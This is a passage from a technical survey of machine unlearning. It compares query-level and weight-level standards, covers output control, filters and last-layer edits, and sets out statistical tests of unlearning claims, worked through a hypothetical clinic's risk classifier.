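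An outsider with fine-tuning access can upload a training file, query the resulting model, and ask whether a retrained model would have responded to the same training in the same way. Two models can give the same answers before fine-tuning and different answers after it, as the f(x) = a·b·x example showed. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) explains that fine-tuning an unlearned language model on a small part of the forget set can bring the forgotten material back.

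The query-level standard can cover a fine-tuning service if each training job counts as a query, so that g includes uploading a file and then questioning the resulting model. This version is still weaker than the weight-level standard, because customers can train the model only in the ways the provider offers. But the provider would have to show that the standard holds for every file a customer might upload. The weight-level standard may be easier to meet, since it covers all further training automatically.

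Fine-tuning services can also close. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and since 2 July it has refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will also be unable to create jobs. During this shutdown, different customers have different levels of access to the same closed model.

OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models running after the fine-tuning service ends, until it retires the base model. For GPT-4.1, that is due on 14 January 2027, and some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to use a model after that. If a provider unlearns a record from the base model and does nothing else, copies that customers fine-tuned earlier are still based on the old weights and keep whatever they learned from the record. The provider has to include these copies in its unlearning claim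 or shut them down.

### Downloaded weights

Someone who downloads the clinic's classifier can query and train it in private, read the numbers that pass between its layers, and calculate how each record would change the weights in further training. Rate limits, filters and blocked settings no longer help, because the downloader runs the model without them. The downloader can also compare any property of the weights with the same property of retrained models, so only the weight-level standard covers this case.

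The clinic could shut down an API if someone found a new way to extract records, but it can't recall a downloaded model, which stays exposed to any attack invented later. If the clinic unlearns the patient's records and uploads a new file, people who downloaded the old one still have it and can compare the two.

### Comparing the model before and after

Even an API user can make this comparison. Suppose a practice scored the same 200 patients in March, before the deletion, and in June, after it. If the clinic retrained from scratch, most of the risks will have moved a little, because individual predictions vary between training runs. If the clinic adjusted the old model instead, 199 risks may be almost unchanged, while the withdrawn patient's falls from 0.93 to 0.66. Retrained models would also give her about 0.66, so her June score looks normal on its own, but comparing it with the March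 score singles her out.

If an outsider has the weights from before and after unlearning, the difference between them can contain the deleted record. For example, logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a risk. One way to unlearn a record x is to take a step that increases the model's error on it, which adds η(p − y)·x to the weights. Here η is the step size, p is the predicted risk, and y is 1 if the patient was admitted and 0 if not.

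Suppose her record is (1.2, −0.5, 2.0), her predicted risk is 0.7, she was admitted, and η is 0.1. The weights change by −0.03 times her record, or (−0.036, 0.015, −0.06), and the constant changes by −0.03. Anyone with both versions of the model can recover her record by dividing the first three changes by the last.

In neural networks the effect is less clear, partly because most methods also train on the retain set during unlearning. Maheri and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2021) and Bertran and colleagues (2024), who found that even models that had resisted membership inference could become vulnerable after a deletion.

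Maheri and colleagues tested how well an attack could tell forgotten images from images the model had never seen, for six published unlearning methods. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen forgotten image a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also tested their defence, WARP, which changes the weights in ways that barely affect the model's answers on the retain set. This is possible because many different weights give nearly the same answers, like the pairs (t, 2/t) in the f(x) = a·b·x example.

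| Unlearning method | AUC from the unlearned model's outputs | AUC from both models' weights | AUC from both models' weights, with WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.545 | 0.642 | 0.614 |
| SCRUB | 0.543 | 0.700 | 0.657 |
| PGU | 0.636 | 0.659 | 0.533 |
| SalUn | 0.572 | 0.721 | 0.705 |
| SF | 0.509 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| BadTeacher | 0.725 | 0.938 | 0.907 |

SF leaks almost nothing through its outputs but leaks clearly through its weights. For the 1% of forgotten images that the model had memorised most strongly, the outputs alone gave an AUC of 0.91 for PGU and SalUn, so a patient with a rare disease could be far more exposed than these averages suggest. WARP reduced the AUC in every row, though only slightly for BadTeacher. Maheri and colleagues report that its largest improvement with access to the weights was 92%, for PGU, but PGU's AUC fell from 0.659 to 0.533, which removes 79% of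 the excess over 0.5.

This experiment compares forgotten images with unseen ones, whereas both standards compare unlearned models with retrained ones. Someone with the original model could often recognise the forgotten images even if the operator had retrained perfectly, since the original model was trained on them. The jump between the first two columns therefore combines the effect of seeing the weights with the effect of having the original model.

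Forgotten images rebuilt from the change in weights were rough copies. They scored 10.7 decibels on average without WARP and 7.4 with it, on a scale where a good copy scores about 30.

### Why neither standard covers both versions

Both standards compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, not with the old model. An unlearned model can therefore meet the weight-level standard perfectly and still reveal the deleted record to someone who also has the old model.

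Suppose a clinic's "model" is the total number of days that four patients spent in hospital, plus random noise. The stays are 2, 4, 6 and 20 days and the noise is 1.3, so the clinic publishes 33.3. When the fourth patient withdraws, the clinic subtracts 20 and publishes 13.3. Retraining would give 12 plus fresh noise, which has the same distribution as 12 plus the old noise, so the update meets the weight-level standard with ε = 0. But anyone who saw both totals can subtract them and get exactly 20, her length of stay. If the clinic had drawn new noise, say −2.1, it would have published 9.9, and the difference of 23.4 would only have been an estimate of her stay.

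One fix is to require that the pair of old and unlearned models be indistinguishable from the pair of old and freshly retrained models. The clinic's shortcut fails this test because the old and unlearned totals always differ by exactly 20, while the difference between the old and retrained totals varies.

Even perfect retraining can reveal private data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that if an operator publishes an exact sum before and after a deletion, the difference is the deleted value. A deletion can also expose people who never asked for one. Suppose five patients are aged 31, 40, 52, 60 and 71, and the clinic publishes the median, 52. If the 60-year-old withdraws and the clinic then publishes the lower of the two middle values as the median, it reveals that another patient is 40.

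Cohen and colleagues prove that even perfect retraining can't guarantee the privacy of people whose data remains. They construct a task that an algorithm can perform with differential privacy on fixed data. If the algorithm also retrains perfectly after each deletion, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the entire dataset. They designed the task to make this attack possible, and their basic version allows a larger δ than researchers usually accept, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary classifiers leak this badly.

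Chourasia and Shah exclude before-and-after comparisons from their analysis because they hold that the right to erasure doesn't cover information published before the request. That may be a correct reading of the law, but it doesn't help a patient whose insurer saved the old file. To protect her, the operator has to act before anyone asks for deletion and limit what the first release reveals, for example by training the original model with differential privacy.

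### Leaks that build up over many releases

Stored state can leak a deleted record to an outsider who never saw the old model but watches enough later releases. Chourasia and Shah prove that no per-release guarantee with ε above zero rules this out.

A series of models can reveal a withdrawn patient's data even if each model meets a strong unlearning guarantee. Suppose the clinic's software stores a hidden bit recording whether the patient had diabetes. Each new model contains an unused parameter, set to 0 or 1, that matches the bit 52.5% of the time. In a retrained model, the parameter is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each release on its own satisfies ε ≈ 0.05. But an observer who guesses the more common value is right about 64% of the time after 52 weekly releases, and about 94% of the time after 1,000.

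The clinic can prevent this by starting each update from the published model and the remaining data, and keeping nothing else that her records influenced. Everything it later releases is then post-processing of the first model published after the deletion, so that model's ε and δ cover the whole series. This holds only if later deletion requests don't depend on what the old models revealed about her. If they do, Chourasia and Shah show that differential privacy for the remaining records limits the damage, with a bound that grows with each earlier release the requesters could see.

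### The clinic's classifier, released five ways

The table assumes that the clinic meets these conditions for later updates. Every row except the last also assumes that nobody kept anything from before the deletion. If a practice logged old scores, the comparison of pairs must also be applied to its log and the new answers.

| How the clinic releases the model | What outsiders see | Weakest standard that covers it |
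|---|---|---|
| API that returns "high risk" or "low risk" | Labels for any records they choose, including altered versions of the patient's | Query-level, for labels, up to the total number of adaptive queries that all accounts can send |
| API that returns the risk or the logit | Exact scores, and anything they can compute from them | Query-level, for the full scores, up to the same total |
| API with a fine-tuning service | Scores, and the answers of models trained further on their own data | Query-level, with each fine-tuning job counted as a query |
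| Weights for download | Every parameter, unlimited private queries and any further training, permanently | Weight-level, for the published model |
| Weights for download, with the earlier version already public | Both sets of weights and the difference between them | Weight-level, for the old and new models as a pair; hiding what retraining itself would reveal also requires a private first release |

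## Closed APIs: when matching outputs is enough

If outsiders see only the model's answers, a strong query-level guarantee that covers every query they can send is enough to stop them from reliably telling whether the clinic retrained. Also matching the weights would add no protection against them, and it would require either full retraining or enough random noise to risk damaging the model.

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that unlearning for privacy makes sense only behind an API, because nobody can withdraw data from weights that people have already downloaded. They overlook the case where an owner deletes the data before first publishing the model.

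There is a separate question about closed APIs, which is whether the answers have to match a retrained model's at all.

### Dropping the retrained model

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that a model's answers don't have to match those of a model that never trained on the data. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal private facts about that person over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts.

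Retraining a model without the unwanted data can leave the harm in place, as in the Spiderman example. The image generator CommonCanvas-XL-C produced recognisable pictures of SpongeBob even though its training set contained no copyrighted images of him to remove.

Their definition uses a grading function that scores each answer, and a threshold. An answer is admissible if its score reaches the threshold. A method achieves (α,β)-output control, with α no larger than β, if

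Pr[answer is admissible] ≥ 1 − α on inputs like the retain set, and

Pr[answer is not admissible] ≥ β on inputs like the forget set.

For the clinic's letter-writing model, an admissible letter could be one that states the patient's diagnosis correctly. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, at least 95 in 100 letters about the remaining patients must state the diagnosis correctly, and at most 1 in 100 letters about the withdrawn patient may do so. A patient can understand these numbers more easily than ε. The definition doesn't limit how much the model may differ from a retrained one.

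The claim is weak unless β is much larger than α. If both are 0.05, a model that gives the right diagnosis in 95% of all letters, including those about the withdrawn patient, satisfies the definition even though the clinic has changed nothing. The bound also applies to each answer separately. If each draft has a 1% chance of containing the patient's diagnosis, someone who requests 500 drafts should expect about five that contain it, and has less than a 1% chance of seeing none if the drafts are independent.

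The paper suggests certifying the bounds with learn-then-test, an existing statistical method that chooses the threshold using a sample of graded answers. The clinic can write hundreds of prompts about the patient for its letter model, but it has only her four records for its classifier. Even if none of the four answers were admissible, the clinic could be 95% confident only that the rate of admissible answers is below about 53%.

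The definition also works badly when a model has only two possible answers. If admissible means correct, β = 0.95 forces the classifier to mislabel the patient at least 95% of the time. Anyone who knows about the deletion can then usually get the right label by reversing the one given. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay warn of a related danger, that giving every forgotten input the same fixed output would let an observer identify those inputs. They disallow such simple rules, but the two inequalities still permit them.

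The definition also doesn't fit some harms, such as toxicity. It requires a property, such as correctness, that the operator wants in answers on the retain set but not on the forget set. Nobody wants toxic answers on either. If the grader gives high scores to polite answers, the second inequality requires impolite answers on the forget set. If it gives high scores to toxic answers, the first inequality requires toxic answers on the retain set. The paper lists toxicity among the harms its definition covers, but an operator would need a different condition for it, such as a limit on toxic answers everywhere.

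Output control can also conflict with matching a retrained model. The paper's retrained classifier still recognised 33% of the removed images, while with β = 0.95 the unlearned classifier could recognise at most 5%. The retrained model is therefore at least 6.6 times as likely to label one of those images correctly, so ε must be at least 1.9 if δ is zero. An outsider could usually tell the two models apart by sending twenty such images.

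Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay answer three objections:

- **Data protection law mainly regulates the use of data, not a model's outputs.** They accept that output bounds alone may not satisfy such a law, but say that people also want unlearning for other reasons. They recommend separate research on stopping people from reconstructing training data from weights. This doesn't help the clinic, whose patient has made exactly this kind of deletion request.
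- **Someone has to choose the grading function in advance, while indistinguishability covers every harm at once.** They reply that this generality is misleading and that an explicit grading function shows which harm the operator is controlling. They are right that indistinguishability can't prevent harms that retraining leaves in place. But it does limit leaks that nobody thought to grade, whereas a bound on diagnoses doesn't stop a letter from revealing the patient's address.
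- **The bounds assume that future queries resemble the graded sample, which may not be true if someone is searching for prompts that recover the forgotten data.** They consider this manageable and cite statistical methods for changing data. Those methods generally need some information about how the queries have changed, and an attacker won't provide it.

Their proposal does have the practical advantage that anyone with labelled examples can check an output bound. Checking a query-level claim requires a comparison with retrained models, and the operator was trying to avoid retraining.

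### Whether output control is unlearning

In *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, the slides for their paper *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve "machine unlearning" for claims that compare a model with one retrained without the forget set. They value output control but would call it suppression, refusal, editing or alignment, depending on what it does. They also accept a comparison of behaviour, so a query-level claim about a closed API can count as unlearning for them, but an (α,β) claim can't.

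Training data can give a model a general ability, called a derived capability, as well as facts it can repeat. For example, a company might train a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and later have to remove them. If it only blocks those solutions, the model may still solve new problems better than it would have without them. A model retrained without the solutions would lose that improvement.

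A query-level test that includes new mathematics problems could detect the difference, but an output bound could do so only if the operator had thought to grade new problems. Poisoned data, which an attacker plants to create a hidden behaviour, raises the same difficulty. *Position* cites Pawelczyk and colleagues, who found that existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour.

The two sides agree on much of the evidence. *Position* accepts that a retrained model can invent facts, or repeat forgotten information that also appears in the retain set. It agrees that refusing to answer is often enough if the operator only wants to control what users see. It would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each implies a specific guarantee and baseline.

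The difference affects what the clinic can honestly tell the patient. If it has only installed a filter, saying "we have unlearned your records" would mislead her. It could say "at most one in 100 of our letters mentions your diagnosis", if that is accurate, as long as it also tells her that the model was trained on her records.

### When the weights don't stay private

The query-level standard relies on the operator's good faith, as Baumhauer and colleagues warn. But even an honest operator can lose control of the weights if someone breaches its security or an employee copies the files.

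The clinic can include this risk in its claim. Let p be the chance that the weights leak, and assume it is the same whether or not the clinic retrained. A leak can add at most p to the probability of any event, so a guarantee of (ε,δ) for the answers becomes (ε,δ + p). Even a small risk of a leak can be much larger than δ. With a 2% chance of a leak each year, p is about 0.1 after five years, while the customary limit for δ, one divided by the clinic's 12,000 records, is about 0.00008.

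Routine maintenance can bring back forgotten material even without a leak. Further fine-tuning can do this, and *Position* cites a study in which it also happened after quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. API providers commonly do both, so they must recheck any query-level claim of unlearning after each update.

A provider that might publish the weights later should also keep the retain set, because it may have to retrain the model to meet the weight-level standard before release.

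### Prompts and filters

The simplest methods leave the model unchanged and control its inputs or outputs. A provider can add an instruction to every user's prompt, block certain questions, or check each answer before sending it. These methods aim to suppress content, not to match a retrained model.

Thaker and colleagues compared guardrails with fine-tuning, assuming curious but honest users who ask ordinary questions and don't adapt them to get around the protection.

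In one test, researchers told several models to answer as if they had never known the Harry Potter books, without mentioning that they had unlearned anything. GPT-4 rated 300 answers for familiarity with the books. The instruction halved the score of Llama-2-7b, a small open model, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. The instruction also reduced the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 58% to 19%, while 120 steps of fine-tuning reduced it only to 56%. The instruction worked better on larger models.

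The instruction had no effect on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The researchers started with a model trained on all the answers and tested filters meant to block the answers about certain authors. The table gives the share of questions that the system correctly refused or answered.

| Filter | Refused, 2 forgotten authors | Answered, remaining authors | Refused, 20 forgotten authors | Answered, remaining authors |
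|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether the answer mentions a listed author | 95% | 99.8% | 92% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7b, asked the same | 83% | 75% | 93% | 21% |
| Llama-2-7b with a trained classification layer | 97% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Search for the author's name | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Searching for names works well here because nearly every question names exactly one author. With 20 authors on the list, the untrained Llama filter blocked most of the questions it should have let through. A hospital might not be able to use GPT-4 as its filter, because it would have to send patient data to another company.

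A filter also has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for Spiderman probably needs training on images of Spiderman, so the information remains in the system even if the model no longer contains it. Similarly, to block letters about the withdrawn patient by searching for her name, the clinic has to keep her name on a list.

Thaker and colleagues accept that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model. They argue that this matters little because a real adversary wouldn't have both models. But an adversary can tell the two apart with only a rough idea of how a retrained model behaves. If retrained models refuse 1% of questions about a patient and the filtered service refuses 95%, someone starting from even odds can ask one question and guess correctly 97% of the time whether the answer came from the filtered service. An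 insurer could even submit a long list of names and assume that the people it gets refusals for had asked for deletion.

An output filter can't protect the clinic's classifier, because the label "high risk" doesn't show whose record produced it. Thaker and colleagues had the same problem with multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, so they filtered the questions instead. If the clinic filtered inputs by matching the patient's exact record, a user could get past the filter by changing the patient's age by a year.

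Filters can still be useful as a stopgap, and Thaker and colleagues suggest using prompts to hide withdrawn data until the provider can fine-tune the model. Newer methods act while the model generates text. One example is *GUARD* (2025), which was tested on TOFU, news articles and the Harry Potter books. *Position* classes it as a constraint on which words the model may generate. It also aims at suppression and leaves the weights unchanged.

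### Corrections from a small helper model

A provider can also correct a large model's logits using smaller models. In one version, it trains one small model on all the data and another on the retain set alone, which takes much less compute than retraining the large model. At each word, it calculates how much the forget set changed the small models' logits and subtracts that change from the large model's logits.

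For example, the letter model may be choosing the next word in a sentence about the withdrawn patient:

| | lupus | asthma | eczema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logits | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Small model trained on everything | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Small model trained on the retain set | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrected logits | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If these are the only three choices, the correction lowers the probability of "lupus" from 84% to 9%.

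This version aims to match retraining, and it succeeds if and only if the patient's records changed the logits of the large and small models by the same amount. If they raised the logit for "lupus" by 5 in the large model but by 4 in the small one, the corrected logit would still be 1 too high. Large models often memorise more than small ones, so this error is likely.

A version that needs less compute trains one helper on the forget set and subtracts a multiple of its logits from the original model's. This is closer to suppression, because it can also remove what a retrained model would have known from other data. Both versions keep a helper trained on the forget set, so the patient's records influence two stored models. *Position* groups these corrections with filters because the original weights stay the same.

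### Edits next to the last layer

Other methods edit the model just before its final scores, where the last layer converts a list of internal numbers, called features, into logits.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, insert a small matrix between the features and the last layer. The matrix discards directions in which the features of the data to be forgotten vary a lot and keeps those in which the features of the retained data vary a lot. The method chooses these directions by minimizing the sum of the squares of two shares, the share of forgotten variation that it keeps and the share of retained variation that it loses.

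Take a model with two features, and suppose the matrix can keep only one:

| Feature | Variance, retained data | Variance, forgotten data | Total if the matrix keeps this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | (1/5)² + (1/10)² = 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 4 | (4/5)² + (9/10)² = 1.45 |

The method would keep feature A.

The idea comes from Fang and colleagues' finding that the features of the forgotten and remaining data were easier to separate in a model retrained without a whole class than in the original. Their method aims to match retraining, which they use as the benchmark, but the optimisation doesn't measure the distance to a retrained model. The separation was weaker when they removed individual records, which is what the clinic would need to do. The original weights stay frozen, so anyone who gets hold of them can remove the matrix and recover the old model.

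### Linear filtration, step by step

Linear filtration, Baumhauer and colleagues' edit to the last layer, also aims to match a retrained model's outputs. The simplest way to delete a class, cutting its output from the last layer, leaves unusually low logits for pictures of that class, because the network has learned to give those pictures low scores for every other class. Filtration raises the remaining logits to a more normal level.

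Suppose a classifier has three classes, and their average logits are:

| Pictures of | Average logits |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | (8, 2, 0) |
| Class 2 | (1, 7, 1) |
| Class 3 | (0, 2, 7) |

Cutting deletes class 1 by removing the first number from each list. This leaves (2, 0) for pictures of class 1, (7, 1) for class 2 and (2, 7) for class 3. The remaining logits average 1 for pictures of class 1 and 4.25 for pictures of the other two classes.

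Filtration adds the difference, 3.25, to both class 1 logits, giving (5.25, 3.25). It then finds the matrix that turns the original averages into (5.25, 3.25), (7, 1) and (2, 7), and multiplies the last layer by it. The operator can then delete the old last layer.

For their airplane test, Baumhauer and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. They trained 100 networks on all the classes and 100 without airplanes, then made the first group forget airplanes. The guessing programs trained on the logits from 70 networks of each kind and were tested on the other 30 of each. The table shows their advantage on airplane pictures.

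| Method | Nearest neighbour | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the airplane output | 0.609 | 0.457 | 0.590 |
| Linear filtration | 0.146 | 0.110 | 0.093 |
| Use random numbers as the average logits for airplanes | 0.634 | 0.579 | 0.582 |
| Use zeros as the average logits for airplanes | 0.642 | 0.566 | 0.575 |

The nearest-neighbour program was right about 80% of the time after simple cutting and 57% after filtration. Filtration helped less on other data, where the program's advantage fell from 0.593 to 0.327 for a deleted handwritten digit, and from 0.467 to 0.381 when the researchers removed four of 40 people from a face recogniser.

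The programs used only one picture's logits at a time. A guesser who combined many answers from the same model could do better. If each guess were right 57% of the time and the guesses were independent, a majority vote over 101 pictures would be right about 93% of the time. But errors on the same model are probably correlated, so the real gain would be smaller.

There is also a limit to what filtration can achieve. In the three-class example, any set of logits is a mixture of the three averages, say t₁ times the first, t₂ times the second and t₃ times the third. Both methods multiply the logits by a matrix, so each turns the mixture into the same mixture of its new averages:

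cutting gives t₁·(2, 0) + t₂·(7, 1) + t₃·(2, 7), and

filtration gives t₁·(5.25, 3.25) + t₂·(7, 1) + t₃·(2, 7).

The results differ by t₁·(3.25, 3.25), so filtration adds the same amount to both remaining logits. The model computes each probability by raising e to the power of the logit and dividing by the total of these powers. Adding c to every logit multiplies each power and the total by e^c, which cancels. The two methods therefore give exactly the same probabilities for every input.

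For an average picture of class 1, both (2, 0) and (5.25, 3.25) give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. For a picture with original logits (6, 4, 1), t₁ is about 0.71. Cutting produces (4, 1) and filtration produces about (6.3, 3.3), and both give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The same argument applies to any number of classes. It also fits the experiment, in which filtration changed none of the labels that cutting had produced.

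Filtration therefore improves on cutting the output only if outsiders can see raw logits. If the API returns labels, probabilities or log probabilities, the two methods give exactly the same answers. The filtered logits determine the probabilities, so someone who sees only probabilities can't do better than the best possible guesser with filtered logits. The provider of such an API gets this protection just by cutting the output.

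## Testing a claim about outputs

An operator can test whether its model's answers match a retrained model's even if it can't prove that they do. Suppose the clinic has adjusted its classifier to forget the withdrawn patient, and its API returns risks. The clinic wants to know whether someone who sees only those risks could tell that it didn't retrain.

### The test in six steps

1. The clinic trains several models from scratch on the retain set, each with its own random seed.
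2. It trains the same number of models on all the data, then runs its unlearning method on each of them.
3. It chooses the queries, such as the patient's four records, altered copies of them and the records of similar patients.
4. It sends every query to every model and stores exactly what the API would return, with the same rounding and filters.
5. It uses some of the models to find a rule that separates unlearned from retrained ones.
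6. It applies the rule to the other models, counts the mistakes and converts the error rates into a lower bound on ε.

Steps 5 and 6 need different models because a rule seems to work better on the models used to choose it. Suppose unlearning works perfectly, so that both kinds of model come from the same distribution, and the clinic has 100 of each. In more than a third of such tests, some cut-off will have at least five models of one kind beyond it and only one of the other. The clinic would then estimate ε to be at least ln 5, or 1.6, when the true value is 0. In the NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition, Triantafillou and colleagues chose their attacks and measured them on the same models. They later found that this hadn't changed the ranking of the methods.

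To save computing time, the competition shortened step 2 by training one original model and unlearning from it many times. A later comparison showed that this shortcut underrated one of the best entries, which added no random noise. That entry's unlearned models probably stayed too close to their shared starting point to cover the range that retraining produces.

Even with shortcuts, the test takes far more compute than the retraining that unlearning is meant to replace. The most careful version that Triantafillou and colleagues ran repeats a test 20 times with 1,024 models on each side, which takes 20,480 retrained models and 20,480 original ones. Reusing models between repetitions gave similar scores and the same ranking. An operator can spread the compute over many deletion requests only if it has good evidence that the method works equally well on forget sets it hasn't tested.

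### Turning errors into a bound on ε

As before, a is the rate of false alarms (retrained models called unlearned) and b the rate of misses. Solving the two inequalities that tie them to ε gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − b − δ)/a) and ε ≥ ln((1 − a − δ)/b),

and the larger of the two is the lower bound.

Suppose the clinic's rule is "unlearned if the patient's risk is below 0.5". It flags 40 of 100 unlearned models and 10 of 100 retrained ones, so a is 0.10 and b is 0.60. If δ is too small to matter, the formulas give ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 and ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41, and the estimate is the larger value, 1.39.

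This estimate treats the two counts as exact, but another 100 models of each kind would give slightly different counts. The clinic can be 97.5% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 17.6%, and 97.5% confident that the true share of unlearned models the rule flags is above 30.3%. It can be at least 95% confident that both are true, so the evidence supports only ε ≥ ln(0.303/0.176) = 0.54.

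The same caution applies to a rule that makes no mistakes. Suppose the clinic tests such a rule on 100 models a side. The formulas would divide by zero and give an infinite ε. But if the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 models is (1 − p)^100, which is still 2.5% when p is 0.0362. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident only that both error rates are at most 0.0362, which gives

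ε ≥ ln((1 − 0.0362)/0.0362) = ln 26.6 ≈ 3.3.

The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of models.

| Models a side, no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Largest ε the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 512 | 0.72% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.6 |

With five or fewer models in each group, this method can't establish a positive lower bound on ε, even if the rule for telling the groups apart makes no mistakes. Beyond about 100 models per group, raising the bound by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many models.

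### Why a failed attack shows so little

These formulas give only a lower bound, because another rule might separate the two groups when the one tested can't. For example, the risks the unlearned models predict for the patient might have the right average but vary too little. Suppose 90 of 100 unlearned models put her risk between 0.64 and 0.68, while only 20 of 100 retrained models do, and the rest of each group are split evenly on either side. A single cut-off at either edge of that band classifies 135 of the 200 models correctly, but a rule that uses both edges classifies 170 correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues found that they needed rules with one cut-off and rules with two, because some unlearning methods produced much more sharply peaked outputs than retraining. They didn't use rules with three or more cut-offs, which might have fitted chance patterns in the sample.

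The attack may also be weak. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, scored unlearning methods from 0 to 1, where 1 means their strongest attack had no advantage. An image classifier scored 0.587 without any unlearning. They attribute this partly to the attacks not yet being good enough.

When the API returns few possible answers, the clinic can support its claim by finding an upper bound on ε. If the API returns only "high risk" or "low risk", and the claim covers a single query about one of the patient's records, the guesser can use only how often each label appears. Suppose 60 of 100 retrained models and 55 of 100 unlearned ones label the record "high risk". The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are about 50–70% and 45–65%. If both intervals contain the true rates, which happens at least 90% of the time, ε is at most about 0.6 for this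 query. But four records have 16 possible combinations of labels and 20 records have over a million, so the method soon needs more models than anyone could train.

### The competition's score

The competition's age-estimating model sorted faces into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training photographs, and the organisers kept each person's photographs on the same side of the split. For each entry, they compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones.

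For each forgotten photograph, they recorded the probability a model gave the correct age group and converted it into ln(p/(1 − p)). This quantity, often called the margin, is the clinic's logit when there are only two outcomes. They tried many cut-offs and pairs of cut-offs, estimated ε for each and kept the highest estimate for that photograph.

The organisers gave each photograph a score that halved for each full 0.5 of ε, so a photograph with an ε of 1.2 scored a quarter as much as one with 0.3. They averaged the scores over the forget set and multiplied the average by two ratios of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, one for the retain set and one for new photographs. They also limited each method to about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

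Several entries beat the best published methods, though their designers had worked to raise this score. The simplest method, which just continues training on the retain set, left the model with 93.6% accuracy on the forgotten photographs, clearly above the 85.6% of retrained models. But comparing accuracy is not enough, because several other methods had similar accuracy gaps and very different scores.

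The score is better suited to ranking methods than to supporting a claim about ε. When a rule made no errors, the organisers recorded an infinite ε, although 512 models on each side can support an ε of only 4.9. When only one of the two error rates was zero, they discarded the rule because they assumed they had too few models to measure it. They put no confidence limits on the error rates. Each ε is also based on one number from one photograph, so the score can't detect differences in how a model's answers to several photographs are related.

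### Divergence between margins

Researchers also compare margins without building a guesser. They collect the margins of unlearned and retrained models on the same input and calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. This is the average of ln(probability under unlearning/probability under retraining) over the unlearned models' outputs, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The readout-function certification that Hsu and colleagues describe sets a limit on a divergence such as this one.

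If both sets of margins follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the divergence is the square of the gap between their averages, divided by twice the square of the standard deviation. Suppose retrained models typically give the patient a risk of 0.66 and unlearned ones 0.60, which correspond to margins of 0.66 and 0.41. If each set of margins has a standard deviation of 0.25, the divergence is about 0.53, and the best guesser would be right about 70% of the time.

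A guesser's average advantage can't exceed the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 allows an advantage of at most 0.1. But the divergence can stay small despite rare failures. Suppose 1% of unlearned models return the patient's old risk of 0.93, compared with one in a million retrained models, and the two groups are otherwise the same. The divergence is only about 0.08, although the event is 10,000 times likelier after unlearning. With a few hundred models, the clinic might see the event a few times in unlearned models and never in retrained ones. Its estimate of the divergence would then depend on how it grouped the margins into bins and how it handled empty bins.

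### A game that retraining can't lose

Many papers skip the retrained models and only run a membership inference attack on the unlearned one. Tu and colleagues show that the result can be misleading because an attack can be biased towards certain records. Even a retrained model can then seem to leak, and an approximate method can seem to outperform retraining.

Their alternative is a game in which a referee divides the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. The operator trains on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. The attacker receives the unlearned model and some records, either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and guesses which set they came from. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "forget" in the two cases, averaged over all possible ways of dividing the data.

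Averaging over the divisions removes the bias. Suppose an attacker at the clinic ignores the model and guesses "forget" for every patient over eighty. In one division, 30% of the forget set and 10% of the test set are over eighty, so the attacker appears to have an advantage of 0.2, even if the clinic retrained. If the forget set and the test set are swapped, the retrained model stays the same because it depends only on the retain set, and the attacker's advantage becomes −0.2. The two average to zero. This works for any attacker, so the average advantage against a retrained model is always exactly zero.

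Tu and colleagues therefore propose using just two divisions, one the swapped version of the other. This takes much less compute than the six-step test because it requires no retrained models. Two divisions chosen at random would not work, because Tu and colleagues prove that if the two overlap, some attacker can have an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

They also prove that if a method satisfies (ε,δ)-certified removal, no attacker can have an advantage above

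2·(1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

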